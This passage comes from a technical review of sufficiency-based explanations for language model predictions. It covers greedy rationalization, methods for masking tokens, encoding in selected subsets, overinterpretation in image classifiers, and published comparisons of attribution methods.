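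If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, repeating the 15-hour run on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1,400 GPU-hours. That is a lot for a single researcher but very little compared with what the developer used to train the model. The model needs to be fine-tuned only once and can then be used to explain any number of predictions. Access is a bigger obstacle, because people who use a model through a company's interface usually can't train it on partial texts.

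The other objection is harder to answer. The small change in perplexity shows that the fine-tuned GPT-2 predicts complete texts about as well as the original, but two models can have the same perplexity and still disagree on individual words. A researcher can check for this by running both models on the full context and keeping only the cases where they rank the same token first, or where their whole distributions are close. Even then, the two models could reach the same prediction in different ways.

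Without fine-tuning, the explanation concerns the original model, but it depends on how that model behaves on inputs it would hardly ever receive in use. The original is the right model to test for finding out what GPT-2 does with a lone "the" in the middle of a text. The fine-tuned model is probably better for finding out which words carry the information behind the prediction "Tokyo", provided that the two models agree on the full text. Similarly, Hase and colleagues reject a proposal to judge explanations with a separate model trained on partial inputs, because it may not behave like the model being explained, but they accept retraining the model itself.

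### Ways of making a word absent

Researchers can also try to make partial texts less strange without retraining the model. Each way of removing a word relies on a different assumption:

| Method | What the model receives | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a shorter text with the remaining words side by side | closing the gaps creates no new meaning |
| Attention mask | the remaining words at their original positions | the model treats a gap as an unknown word |
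| Special token | a marker in each gap | the model has learned what the marker means |
| Likely substitutes | a complete text with some invented words | a few fillers can represent all the possible ones |
| Sum over alternatives | every possible complete text, one at a time | the model's probabilities for the fillers are accurate |

Deletion can create phrases that were never in the text. If only "hot" and "dogs" remain from "The hot sun woke the dogs", the model receives the name of a food. Deletion also treats a missing word as nonexistent rather than unknown. Deleting "not" from "The dogs did not" leaves a grammatical text with the opposite meaning, whereas the exact sum would include "not" among the possible fillers.

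An **attention mask** hides the other words while keeping "hot" and "dogs" four positions apart. For a transformer, this is the same as feeding in only those two tokens with their original position codes, as long as the mask applies in every layer. Otherwise, information from the hidden words would reach the prediction through their neighbors. But the repeated "the" came from this kind of input, so a model that wasn't trained on input with gaps may not treat them as unknown words.

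Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measuring accuracy. Attention masks and the MASK token did best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than an attention mask, and setting a token's embedding to zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the MASK token. Averaging over fillers suggested by a language model was often more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because averaging most resembles the exact sum. When most of a sentence is missing, the suggested fillers may add misleading evidence. Hase and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on partial texts and retested all the methods except averaging, and the differences between them almost disappeared.

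These results don't carry over directly to models that predict the next token. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words during their original training, and GPT-style models usually have no such marker. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma 2B on film-review sentences. One was fine-tuned to classify such sentences, and the other was a general instruction-tuned model. They counted an altered sentence as off-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which words to replace:

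| What happened to the chosen words | Off-distribution for the classifier | Off-distribution for the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Hidden with an attention mask | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Replaced with text from another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

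For the instruction-tuned model, only generated text reliably produced normal-looking inputs. The procedure replaced at most half of the words, but a short rationale from a long context leaves out far more. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had also trained the model that generated the text to write words that would change the prediction. That suits a search for words that flip a decision when changed, but it makes a test of sufficiency much stricter than averaging over likely fillers would.

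Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, uses more neutral substitutes. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the context with words predicted by RoBERTa and adjusts each token's score according to how the target's probability changes. It stops when the target stays among the model's top three predictions after it replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. This loosely tests whether the remaining tokens are sufficient, with the gaps filled instead of left empty. On the smallest GPT-2 they used, the method took an average of 244 rounds with RoBERTa's substitutes, compared with 2,154 for random words of the same part of speech and 4,041 for completely random words.

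One reason may be that RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of a gap and can often restore the missing word or something close to it. This is legitimate if the rest of the text implies the word, because the exact sum would also give that word a high weight. But the fillers reflect RoBERTa's probabilities, which might differ from those of the model being explained.

### Summing over every possible token

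For a single missing token, the exact sum is within reach. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compute it with Bayes' rule from the model's own next-token probabilities. The score of the prompt token at position i is

A_i = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

This is a leave-one-out score in which the missing token could be anything in the vocabulary. It needs no retraining, substitute words or special markers, and the model processes only complete texts.

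If the rest of the prompt implies a token, that token gets a score near zero, since making it unknown loses almost no information. Deleting the same token might change the prediction a lot by making the text ungrammatical. The two methods can therefore score common function words such as "of" and "the" differently.

Negative scores can help trace the cause of a bad response. In one prompt, a text began with the label "Passage", which Llama 3.2 1B splits into the tokens "Pass" and "age". The model gave a muddled response, and "age" had a negative score. The model ranked "entence" higher in that position, as if to complete the word "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the response became coherent.

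They ran eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. The number of runs needed grows with the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt takes about 1.5 million runs. They suggest summing over only the most probable tokens, but haven't tested how much accuracy this would lose. The exact method also can't test whether a short rationale is sufficient, because dozens of tokens would be unknown at once.

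The sum's accuracy depends on how accurate the model's probabilities for the fillers are. These may be less accurate in chat models, because developers usually fine-tune such models to predict the responses and not the user's messages.

### Evidence from newer models

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, studied prompts that stop partway through a token the model would normally use. Leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they gave it when the prompt ended at a token boundary. Larger models did no better, and often did worse. The problem also occurs when a prompt ends with a complete word, because in Chinese up to a quarter of word boundaries fall inside tokens.

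Rationales made of tokens could cause similar trouble if they keep one piece of a word and drop another. Searching over whole words would avoid this. Xu and colleagues found that exact corrections applied when the model is run work well for prompts that end inside a token, so fixing this problem, unlike the general problem of missing words, doesn't require retraining.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that several language models became less accurate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when common function words and punctuation were removed from the prompt. The drop was especially large on BABILong, which hides facts in a long text. Accuracy fell even when GPT-4o chose the deletions and was told to preserve the meaning. The paper concludes that models store information about the context at these tokens. The unusual style of the shortened text could also explain part of the loss, and deletion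 alone can't separate the two causes. Either way, a rationale consisting only of content words may fail even though it contains all the relevant facts.

Models also often fail to notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify lines removed from a text, and they do this poorly, especially when only a few lines are gone. If a model doesn't notice a deletion, it will process the remaining text as if it were complete, rather than averaging over what the missing lines might have said.

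Removing a large, self-contained block seems to disrupt a model's predictions less than removing scattered words. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) describes models from the older OPT and Pythia families trained to reproduce several documents in order. When a prompt contained the first and third documents but not the second, the models continued correctly with the fourth. This result favors rationales made of whole sentences or passages, though the models only had to recite text they had already learned.

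None of these studies tests compatibility directly, by comparing a recent model's predictions from partial texts with the exact probabilities. Developers can also train a model to handle gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. Such models learn by restoring randomly hidden tokens, and the hidden share varies from none of the text to all of it. They therefore learn to treat the mask token as "no information at this position", and texts full of gaps are normal inputs for them.

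On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. Some of that gap may come from its smaller training budget or from other features that make it easier to interpret. But its training hides tokens at random, so it offers no special protection against the rare subsets that a search might pick out.

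## Whether a sufficient subset shows what the model used

Even a model that handles gaps perfectly can predict a token from words that had little effect on its prediction from the full context. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, discuss film reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A good classifier labels this review negative because of "not great". It would probably also predict "negative" from "terrible" alone, so {terrible} is sufficient, and it is shorter than "not great". But in the full sentence "terrible" describes the day, so the classifier ignores it.

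In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether the same gap exists in practice. The task was to judge whether a first sentence implies a second one, contradicts it or does neither. A RoBERTa model trained on only the second sentences was right 70% of the time, and one trained on both sentences was right 91% of the time. They took examples in which the second sentence, or simple word patterns, was enough to predict the label, and rewrote the first sentence by hand so that the correct label changed. For the second sentence "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the girl's location in the first sentence from a green field to the Sahara.

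The full model gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, so it usually used the first sentence even where it didn't need to. For changes from "neither" to "implies", it gave the new label in only 42% of cases. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

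### Several subsets, one reported

Suppose that in the either-word model, A is the product a customer bought and B is the customer's name. A reader who sees only {A} could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the name.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted such alternatives for an image classifier. They divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. With their widest search, 18% of images had two or more groups with no patch in common. If two groups could share one patch, at least 31% did. (The paper also gives averages of 1.87 and 4.51 groups per image, which are too high to fit these percentages.)

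Text can also contain repeated evidence. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave Qwen3 32B cybersecurity questions along with six background passages. The three passages that one attribution method ranked highest were enough to raise accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three eliminated only 44% of the gain, presumably because the other passages contained some of the same information.

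The obvious remedy is to report more than one subset. Shitole and colleagues drew graphs that show several sufficient subsets of an image's patches and how the classifier's confidence falls as patches are removed from each. In their user study, people saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and guessed which one the classifier would be more confident about. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the graphs raised participants' accuracy from 57% to 86%, while ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference. Some of the improvement came from the information about removed patches, so the study doesn't show how much a plain list of subsets would help.

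Listing every sufficient subset is infeasible for most contexts, and extracting only subsets that share no words misses those that overlap. A more modest remedy is to use the word "because" more strictly. Darwiche and Hirth allow the statement "the decision was made because of these facts" only if those facts are the sole sufficient reason. Greg's college admission had two sufficient reasons, so under this rule we can't say he was admitted because of either one.

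Deleting each word of the rationale from the full context, one at a time, takes little computation and is often enough to rule out the claim that a language model made its prediction because of those words. If the prediction stays the same after a deletion, some other sufficient subset does not include the deleted word.

### Sufficient by chance

A search that tries enough subsets may find one that works by accident. Suppose a context has 20 tokens besides the last one, which every rationale includes. There are 190 ways to add two of them and 1,140 ways to add three. If each subset has a small probability of putting the target first for no meaningful reason, and the tests are independent, these are the chances of at least one accidental success:

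| Probability per subset | Among the 190 pairs | Among the 1,140 triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 68% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 11% |

The subsets share words, so the tests aren't independent and the figures are only a rough guide. The problem grows quickly with the length of the context. A context of 500 tokens has 20.7 million possible triples.

Greedy rationalization tries only 57 subsets to add three of 20 tokens, so it has fewer opportunities than an exhaustive search to find a subset that is sufficient by chance. Of the two, however, only the exhaustive search guarantees the smallest subset.

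A defender can reply that accidents must be rare when the model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. That is plausible for an unusual target such as "constitutionality" and much less so for "the". One possible control is to run the same search for a token that the model did not predict:

1. Choose several decoy tokens that are about as common as the target.
2. Search for a subset of the same context that puts each decoy first.
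3. Stop at the size of the real rationale. Without a limit the search could run all the way to the full context and still fail, since the full context doesn't put the decoy first.
4. Count how often the search succeeds.

If three words are enough to produce "bark" and also enough to produce four of ten decoys, the rationale is weak evidence that those three words mattered. If three words aren't enough to produce any of the decoys, the success with "bark" is unlikely to be due to chance.

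The control can be too strict, because the context may contain real evidence for a decoy. "Loud" and "dogs" also support "howl", so a short subset that produces "howl" would not be accidental. Searching unrelated texts of the same length for subsets that produce "bark" avoids this problem. Requiring the target to lead the runner-up by a clear margin should also remove many accidental successes.

### When the choice of words carries the answer

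The single hyphen that stood for "negative" in a beer review is an example of encoding, in which the selection of words conveys information that the words themselves do not. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, where they trained a selector and a predictor together on images of handwritten digits. The selector passed only one pixel per image to the predictor, which still identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy.

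One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, so the selector had in effect classified the whole image and used the pixel's position as a code, perhaps one position for a 3 and another for a 7. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution for this kind of joint training selects at most one feature. For text, a selector could select the first word of the context to signal the prediction "bark" and the second to signal "howl".

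Puli and colleagues define encoding in terms of probabilities. A selection encodes if

p(label | chosen words, and the fact that the selector chose them) ≠ p(label | chosen words)

One of their examples has three random bits, a, b and c. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. An explanation shows only a when c is 1, and only b when c is 0. Suppose it shows that a is 1. That value alone gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). Someone who knows how the explanation chooses which bit to show can infer that c is 1, even though the explanation never shows c, and this raises the probability to 0.9.

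The remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose is to train the predictor on subsets chosen at random. Random choices are unrelated to the label, so the predictor has no code to learn. When they judged the one-pixel selections with such a predictor, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about as good as guessing. The selections of their own method, which uses a predictor of this kind throughout, scored 86.7%. (Their random subsets contain about half of the pixels, so a single pixel is an unusual input for this predictor too. The low score is still believable, because a black background pixel gives almost no information about the digit.)

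In greedy rationalization, Vafa and colleagues fine-tune the model on random subsets and never on the rationales the method produces, so the model can't learn to treat the choice of words as a code for the target. But the search still uses the target to choose the words. In the three-bit example, let a be 1 and b be 0. If c is 1, the model predicts 1, and the smallest sufficient subset is {a}. If c is 0, the model predicts 0, and the smallest sufficient subset is {b}. Neither rationale includes c, even though c determines whether the model uses a or b.

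Real data can have the same structure. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will survive. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out why the scan mattered. On artificial data where one feature similarly determines which others are informative, their method always selected that feature, while three jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time.

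Training on random subsets therefore solves only part of the problem. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the maximum score from such a predictor cannot be encoding, but a limit on length can make that maximum unattainable. For example, if an explanation may show only one bit, choosing between a and b according to c scores higher than always showing c, which is uninformative alone. They introduce another score, STRIPE-X, that ranks every explanation without encoding above every one with it. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in the explanations that a language model gave for the sentiment of film reviews, even though the prompt asked for explanations without it.

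A stricter criterion for the same prediction can also reveal the switch. The rank test accepts {a} because a probability of 0.7 is enough to put 1 first, but a test that requires the original 0.9 would return {a, c}.

### Confident on 5% of the pixels

Encoding and chance both bear on a well-known set of results about image classifiers. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the backward selection from the earlier work on sufficient input subsets to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept 5% of each image's pixels and blanked out the rest. These are the accuracies for one network, a ResNet18, and for four people who tried to classify a sample of the images:

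| Who or what classified the images | Pixels kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The network | all | 95.2% |
| The same network | 5%, chosen by backward selection | 94.8% |
| The same network | 5%, chosen at random | 10.1% |
| A second ResNet18 | 5%, chosen for the first network | 25.8% |
| People | 5%, chosen by backward selection | 19.2% |

The first network was slightly more confident about the chosen pixels than about the full photographs. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that make no sense to people. They also saw it in larger photographs, where one network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to be 90% confident. Its subsets included the sky behind a traffic light and the plate and table around a pizza.

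The explanation could be at fault. Random subsets gave chance accuracy, so the subsets that the search found were exceptional, but it had more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. The second network's low accuracy suggests that many of the patterns were specific to the first. The search method also affected where the selected pixels were. For one architecture, they clustered along the bottom edge because of how the algorithm broke ties. A faster algorithm, used for the larger photographs, tended to select pixels near the edges when run on CIFAR-10, so the concentration of pixels along the borders of the larger photographs may come partly from the algorithm.

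Carter and colleagues think the subsets reveal something about the networks and their training data. They argue that a faithful method should return nonsense if the network relies on nonsense, and that a method biased toward sensible-looking explanations would hide the problem. Their main evidence is that new networks trained only on the chosen pixels classified new images, reduced in the same way, with about 95% accuracy. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns and that the first network's overconfidence can't explain the result.

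That experiment is open to the encoding objection because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels in both the training and the test images. A new network could learn to infer that prediction from which pixels were chosen. The reported accuracies support this explanation. ResNet20 networks reached 92.5% when trained on full photographs but 94.9% when trained on pixels that a ResNet18 had chosen. ResNet18 networks fell from 95.2% to 92.5% when trained on pixels that a ResNet20 had chosen. In both cases, the new networks' accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels, which had seen the whole photograph.

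Other results more directly support the idea of a discovery. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and lower confidence would normally make the subsets larger. Training the networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing made the subsets larger and raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images by five to six percentage points. So subset size is related to how well the networks classify complete images.

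The study shows that these networks can make confident predictions from tiny, meaningless patterns, which is a fault in the networks, but it doesn't show that the same pixels produced the prediction when the rest of the photograph was visible. One could test this by changing only those pixels in the complete photograph, or by keeping them and replacing the pizza.

### Answers the model already knows

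Sometimes a model can make the same prediction with very little of the context. If a document states that Tokyo is the capital of Japan and a question about Japan's capital follows, a model that learned this fact in training can answer from the question alone, so the smallest sufficient subset leaves out the whole document. If the context is the beginning of a famous quotation, the last few words may be enough. In such cases, the subset is nearly empty and would be the same whether or not the model used the rest of the context.

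Trinh and colleagues studied this problem for attribution scores. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 questions, they assembled three passages from that collection and three from texts not used in the fine-tuning. They scored the passages with four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, before and after the fine-tuning.

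Scores shifted downward after fine-tuning for the three methods that measure changes in the response's probability. The rankings also changed, with agreement between the two versions of a model at only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Fine-tuning changes more than a model's knowledge, and those other changes may explain some of the disagreement.

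The researchers also used the scores to guess whether each passage contributed through the context or through knowledge in the model's weights. They counted a guess as correct if it matched the collection the passage came from. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is a limited test of what the models used, because a model can still use a passage whose content it already knows.

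Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model could also produce the answer without it. That is reasonable for checking an answer against its sources, but if the goal is to find out what the prediction depended on, the score should be lower when the model could do so, because the prediction then depends less on the passage. Likewise, a nearly empty rationale accurately shows how little context the model needed. It misleads only readers who mistake the few remaining words for the source of the answer.

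If the model still ranks "Tokyo" first when given the question without the document, we can add to the explanation that the document was unnecessary. To test whether the model used the document anyway, we can change it to say that the capital is Kyoto. If the answer switches to "Kyoto", the document can influence the answer. This doesn't quite show that it did so in the original case, because the model may process the text differently when it conflicts with what the model knows.

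### Evidence from inside the model

A model's outputs can't always show which words it used. For example, two programs could both behave like the either-word model. The first looks for A and checks for B only if A is missing, and the second does the reverse. When both words are present, the first program uses A and the second uses B. But their predictions are the same for every possible context, so deleting, masking or replacing words can't distinguish them.

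This is a reason to examine the model's computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat a trained network as containing explanations they can uncover, rather than only record its outputs.

It isn't enough to find traces of a word inside the network. A researcher might train a small classifier to detect from the model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way, whether the film review contained "terrible". *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) concludes that vision and language models preserve information about the input broadly, while their outputs draw on it selectively. The detector would therefore probably succeed even if "terrible" had no effect on the prediction. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that information can be readable from a network's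 activations without affecting its output. Its test for use is an intervention. A piece of information M is unused if setting it to different values leaves the output distribution unchanged:

p(output | set M to m₁) = p(output | set M to m₂)

Researchers can intervene in this way while the model processes the full context. They can block attention so that chosen attention heads can't attend to the position of "terrible". They can also use activation patching, which means running the model on "My day was lovely, but the movie was not great", saving some of the activations at "lovely", and copying them into the run on the original review. If the prediction stays negative with the same confidence, the model probably wasn't using the information at those points. A similar patch from a review that calls the movie "good" should change the prediction.

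Patching every layer at a word's position does little more than replace the word, so researchers learn more by patching particular layers or heads. A researcher could first find the heads through which "terrible" produces "negative" when it is the only word, and then block those heads in the full review. If the prediction doesn't change, the rationale works through heads that the full prediction didn't need. Repeated evidence complicates this test too, because the model may rely on other heads when these are blocked.

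The intermediate steps of the two programs show what each one used. In the first program, removing A triggers the check for B, whereas removing B changes none of the steps, although the prediction stays the same in both cases. Such steps are much harder to find in a language model because it has no labeled check for B, and finding them requires access to the model's weights. Activation patching also has its own off-distribution problem, because it can create combinations of activations that the model would never produce by itself.

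## What direct comparisons of the methods have found

Researchers usually compare explanation methods by testing the words each method picks, because examining a model's internal computation takes a lot of work for a single prediction. In the main comparison that includes greedy rationalization, Vafa and colleagues tested it against six attribution scores, three from gradients and three from attention. They turned each set of scores into a rationale by adding words from the highest score down until the model ranked the target first.

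### Analogies with an irrelevant sentence

Vafa and colleagues' first test uses the prompts about landing in Japan and staying in "the capital", along with similar ones about currencies, opposites, plurals and other related pairs. Each prompt has a distractor in the middle, a sentence unrelated to the answer. They kept 175 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly both with and without the distractor. They then checked whether each rationale included the key word, such as "Japan", and whether it contained any words from the distractor.

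For 50 of the prompts, they also searched for the true minimum by testing every subset from the shortest up. The search finished for 40 of these prompts, and the minimum for each was six tokens or fewer.

| Method | Tokens in the rationale | Length relative to the minimum | Includes the key word | Avoids the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | **7.1** | **1.2** | 100% | **43%** |
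| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 100% | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 99% | 13% |
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 4.1 | 100% | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 99% | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 | 100% | 12% |
| Gradient times embedding | 38.0 | 7.4 | 99% | 1% |

On the prompts where the exhaustive search could finish, the greedy rationales were 1.2 times as long as the minimum, which is a good result for a search with no guarantee. These were the easier prompts, because the exhaustive search couldn't finish the ones with a longer minimum. Greedy rationalization took 0.3 seconds per prompt on average, while the exhaustive search took more than a minute.

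Fine-tuning on partial texts didn't put the other methods at a disadvantage. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the test on the original GPT-2, all six gave even longer rationales.

Whether a rationale avoids the distractor depends partly on its length. In the Japan prompt, 15 of the 35 words belong to the distractor. A rationale made up of the last word and six others picked at random would avoid all 15 about 2% of the time. With 13 others, it would almost never avoid them all. So greedy rationalization's 43% is much better than chance, but the 2% for averaged attention doesn't show that it gives high scores to the wrong words, because it had to add twice as many.

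### Words that people chose

The second test compares rationales with human choices. It uses Lambada, a collection of story passages whose last word people can guess reliably only if they have read more than the final sentence. Vafa and colleagues had volunteers work in pairs:

1. A selector read the whole passage and ranked 15 words by how much they would help someone guess the last word. The first had to be the word just before it.
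2. A predictor saw these words one at a time, with spaces that showed how far apart they were, and made a guess after each one. Nobody told the predictor whether a guess was right.
3. The words on display when the predictor first guessed the target, or a synonym, became the human rationale.

The volunteers annotated 107 passages, none of which contained the target earlier in the text. A second set of volunteers also annotated 15% of the passages. Agreement between the two sets was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

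Human rationales averaged 6.0 words. The table shows how closely each method matched them. Overlap is ERASER's measure, and F1 balances the share of the method's tokens that people also chose against the share of the tokens people chose that the method found.

| Method | Tokens in the rationale | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | **17.9** | **0.25** | **0.35** |
| Attention, all layers | 48.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
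| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gradient norms | 60.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gradient times embedding | 68.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Attention rollout | 73.9 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Length limits these scores too. If people chose six tokens, an 18-token rationale that contains all of them has an F1 of 0.5, while a 49-token rationale can't get above 0.22. (The average for attention is higher than that because lengths vary between passages.)

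Vafa and colleagues point out that after the first five tokens, averaged attention matched the human choices better than greedy rationalization on both measures. Averaged attention fell behind because it then needed many more tokens to recover the model's prediction. It may have started better because attention weights are computed from the full passage, while greedy rationalization chooses its first words with almost no surrounding context.

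Greedy rationales for code overlapped much less with the tokens people chose themselves. Khati and colleagues asked 37 people with experience in machine learning and software to mark the tokens responsible for a model's output in ten examples. The overlap with the greedy rationales was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for generated tests. When shown the rationales, though, 54% of participants agreed with those for code completion and 62% with those for tests. People will accept explanations they wouldn't have produced, so the two ways of measuring plausibility can give very different results. The model's output was wrong in eight of the ten examples, which may have made its rationales harder to anticipate. Participants didn't see explanations from any other method, so the low overlap could come from the greedy search or from the models.

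### Two translation tests

Vafa and colleagues also explained the predictions of a small model that translates German into English. Its context is the German sentence plus the English words it has produced so far, and a rationale can include words from both.

The first translation test used unrelated sentences joined in pairs, along with their translations. Words from one sentence should play no part in translating the other, so any that appear in the rationale for that translation count as errors.

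| Method | Wrong tokens per rationale (German, English) | Rationales with any wrong token (German, English) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | **0.12**, **0.12** | 9%, **2%** |
| Gradient norms | 0.40, 0.44 | **6%**, 6% |
| Attention, all layers | 0.58, 0.80 | 8%, 12% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63, 2.41 | 9%, 24% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08, 1.68 | 23%, 14% |
| Gradient times embedding | 6.25, 5.57 | 42%, 41% |

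Gradient norms and averaged attention included German tokens from the wrong sentence in a smaller share of rationales than greedy rationalization did. But when a gradient-norm rationale did include such tokens, it had about seven of them, compared with one or two for greedy rationalization. If a method ranks the wrong tokens first, it keeps adding tokens until the model returns to its original prediction.

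The other test uses 500 sentence pairs in which people had marked the German words that correspond to each English word. Greedy rationales contained 4.9 German tokens on average, and those of the other methods contained 10.2 to 13.2. The greedy rationales had an overlap of 0.40 with the human markings, while the next best method reached 0.32. The F1 scores were 0.24 and 0.16. (F1 can't be lower than overlap for any single pair of sets, so the two averages must come from different calculations.)

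When Vafa and colleagues looked only at the first German token that each method picked, the advantage disappeared. People had marked that token 66% of the time for averaged attention, 64% for greedy rationalization and 63% for gradient norms.

### What the stopping rule rewards

In both human comparisons, the best attribution methods started about as well as greedy rationalization or better, but did worse relative to it as they added words. The stopping rule makes this likely because a fixed ranking, unlike greedy rationalization, may add several words that carry the same evidence before the prediction returns.

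The rule is fair for someone who wants a short sufficient subset, and the tests are good evidence that greedy rationalization finds shorter subsets than these six scores do. They are much weaker evidence that the words it selects describe the full prediction more accurately. Sufficiency is a standard test of faithfulness, but it can't distinguish the methods here because, as Vafa and colleagues note, every rationale in the comparison is sufficient by construction.

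The results also depend on which methods were compared. Vafa and colleagues left out erasure methods, citing earlier work in which these did worse than other scores. This excluded leave-one-out and the backward selection of Carter and colleagues, which is the closest alternative because it searches directly for sufficient subsets. None of the baselines included a final pass to delete words that had become redundant.

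### The same test with equal lengths

Zhao and Shan repeated the analogy test in 2024 on a GPT-2 with 354 million parameters. For each prompt, they ran greedy rationalization first and then cut every other method's ranking to the same length. Their comparison also includes Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, and their own method, ReAGent.

| Method | Includes the key word | Avoids the distractor | Does both |
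|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% | 49–50% |
| Attention, all layers | 93.6% | 70.7% | 64–71% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% | 64–71% |
| Attention, last layer | 89.8% | 74.5% | 64–75% |
| Gradient times embedding | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0–47% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% | 29–36% |

Zhao and Shan give the first two columns. The last column follows from them, because the share of rationales that pass both checks is at least the sum of the two shares minus 100% and at most the smaller share.

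Attention rollout avoided the distractor far more often than greedy rationalization, but it missed the key word in 64% of cases. A rule that always returned the last few words would avoid the distractor every time and never find "Japan". Three other methods also avoided the distractor more often than greedy rationalization and usually found the key word, but they scored about the same as greedy rationalization on the combined measure.

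Averaged attention avoided the distractor 2% of the time in the original test and 71% of the time here, while greedy rationalization rose from 43% to 67%. Although the two tests used different models and both methods improved, most of the original gap between the methods seems to have come from length.

Zhao and Shan acknowledge that limiting the other methods' rationales to the lengths greedy rationalization chose may favor greedy rationalization. This is true for the key word, which another method might have found with a few more tokens, but a short limit helps the other methods avoid the distractor. Zhao and Shan also didn't report how often the shortened rationales were sufficient, the one requirement that greedy rationalization always meets.

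### Tests of a whole ranking

Because greedy rationalization requires fine-tuning, Zhao and Shan left it out of their main experiments. These compare ReAGent with seven attribution methods on six models. As described earlier, ReAGent repeatedly replaces random words with likely substitutes. If the target's probability falls by d in one round, the running total for each replaced token changes by

log( (1 + d) / (1 − d) )

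and the total for every other token changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A token that matters therefore rises over many rounds, while an irrelevant one rises and falls about equally often. The final scores are a rescaled version of these totals.

To test a method, Zhao and Shan blank out random parts of each token's embedding. In the sufficiency version, tokens with higher scores keep more of their embeddings, and in the comprehensiveness version they lose more. They measure how far the next-token distribution moves and compare this with the result for random scores, so 0 means no better than random. On the analogies, ReAGent averaged 1.14 for sufficiency and 5.40 for comprehensiveness. Integrated gradients came second with 0.45 and 1.87.

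*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tries to correct a flaw in these metrics. A method can do better simply because its scores leave more of the input intact. Suppose one method gives every token a score of 0.9 and another gives every token 0.1. Neither method distinguishes the tokens that matter from the others. But the first does better on both tests, because it keeps 90% of the input in the sufficiency test and removes 90% in the comprehensiveness test. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that all methods keep the same expected amount of the input.

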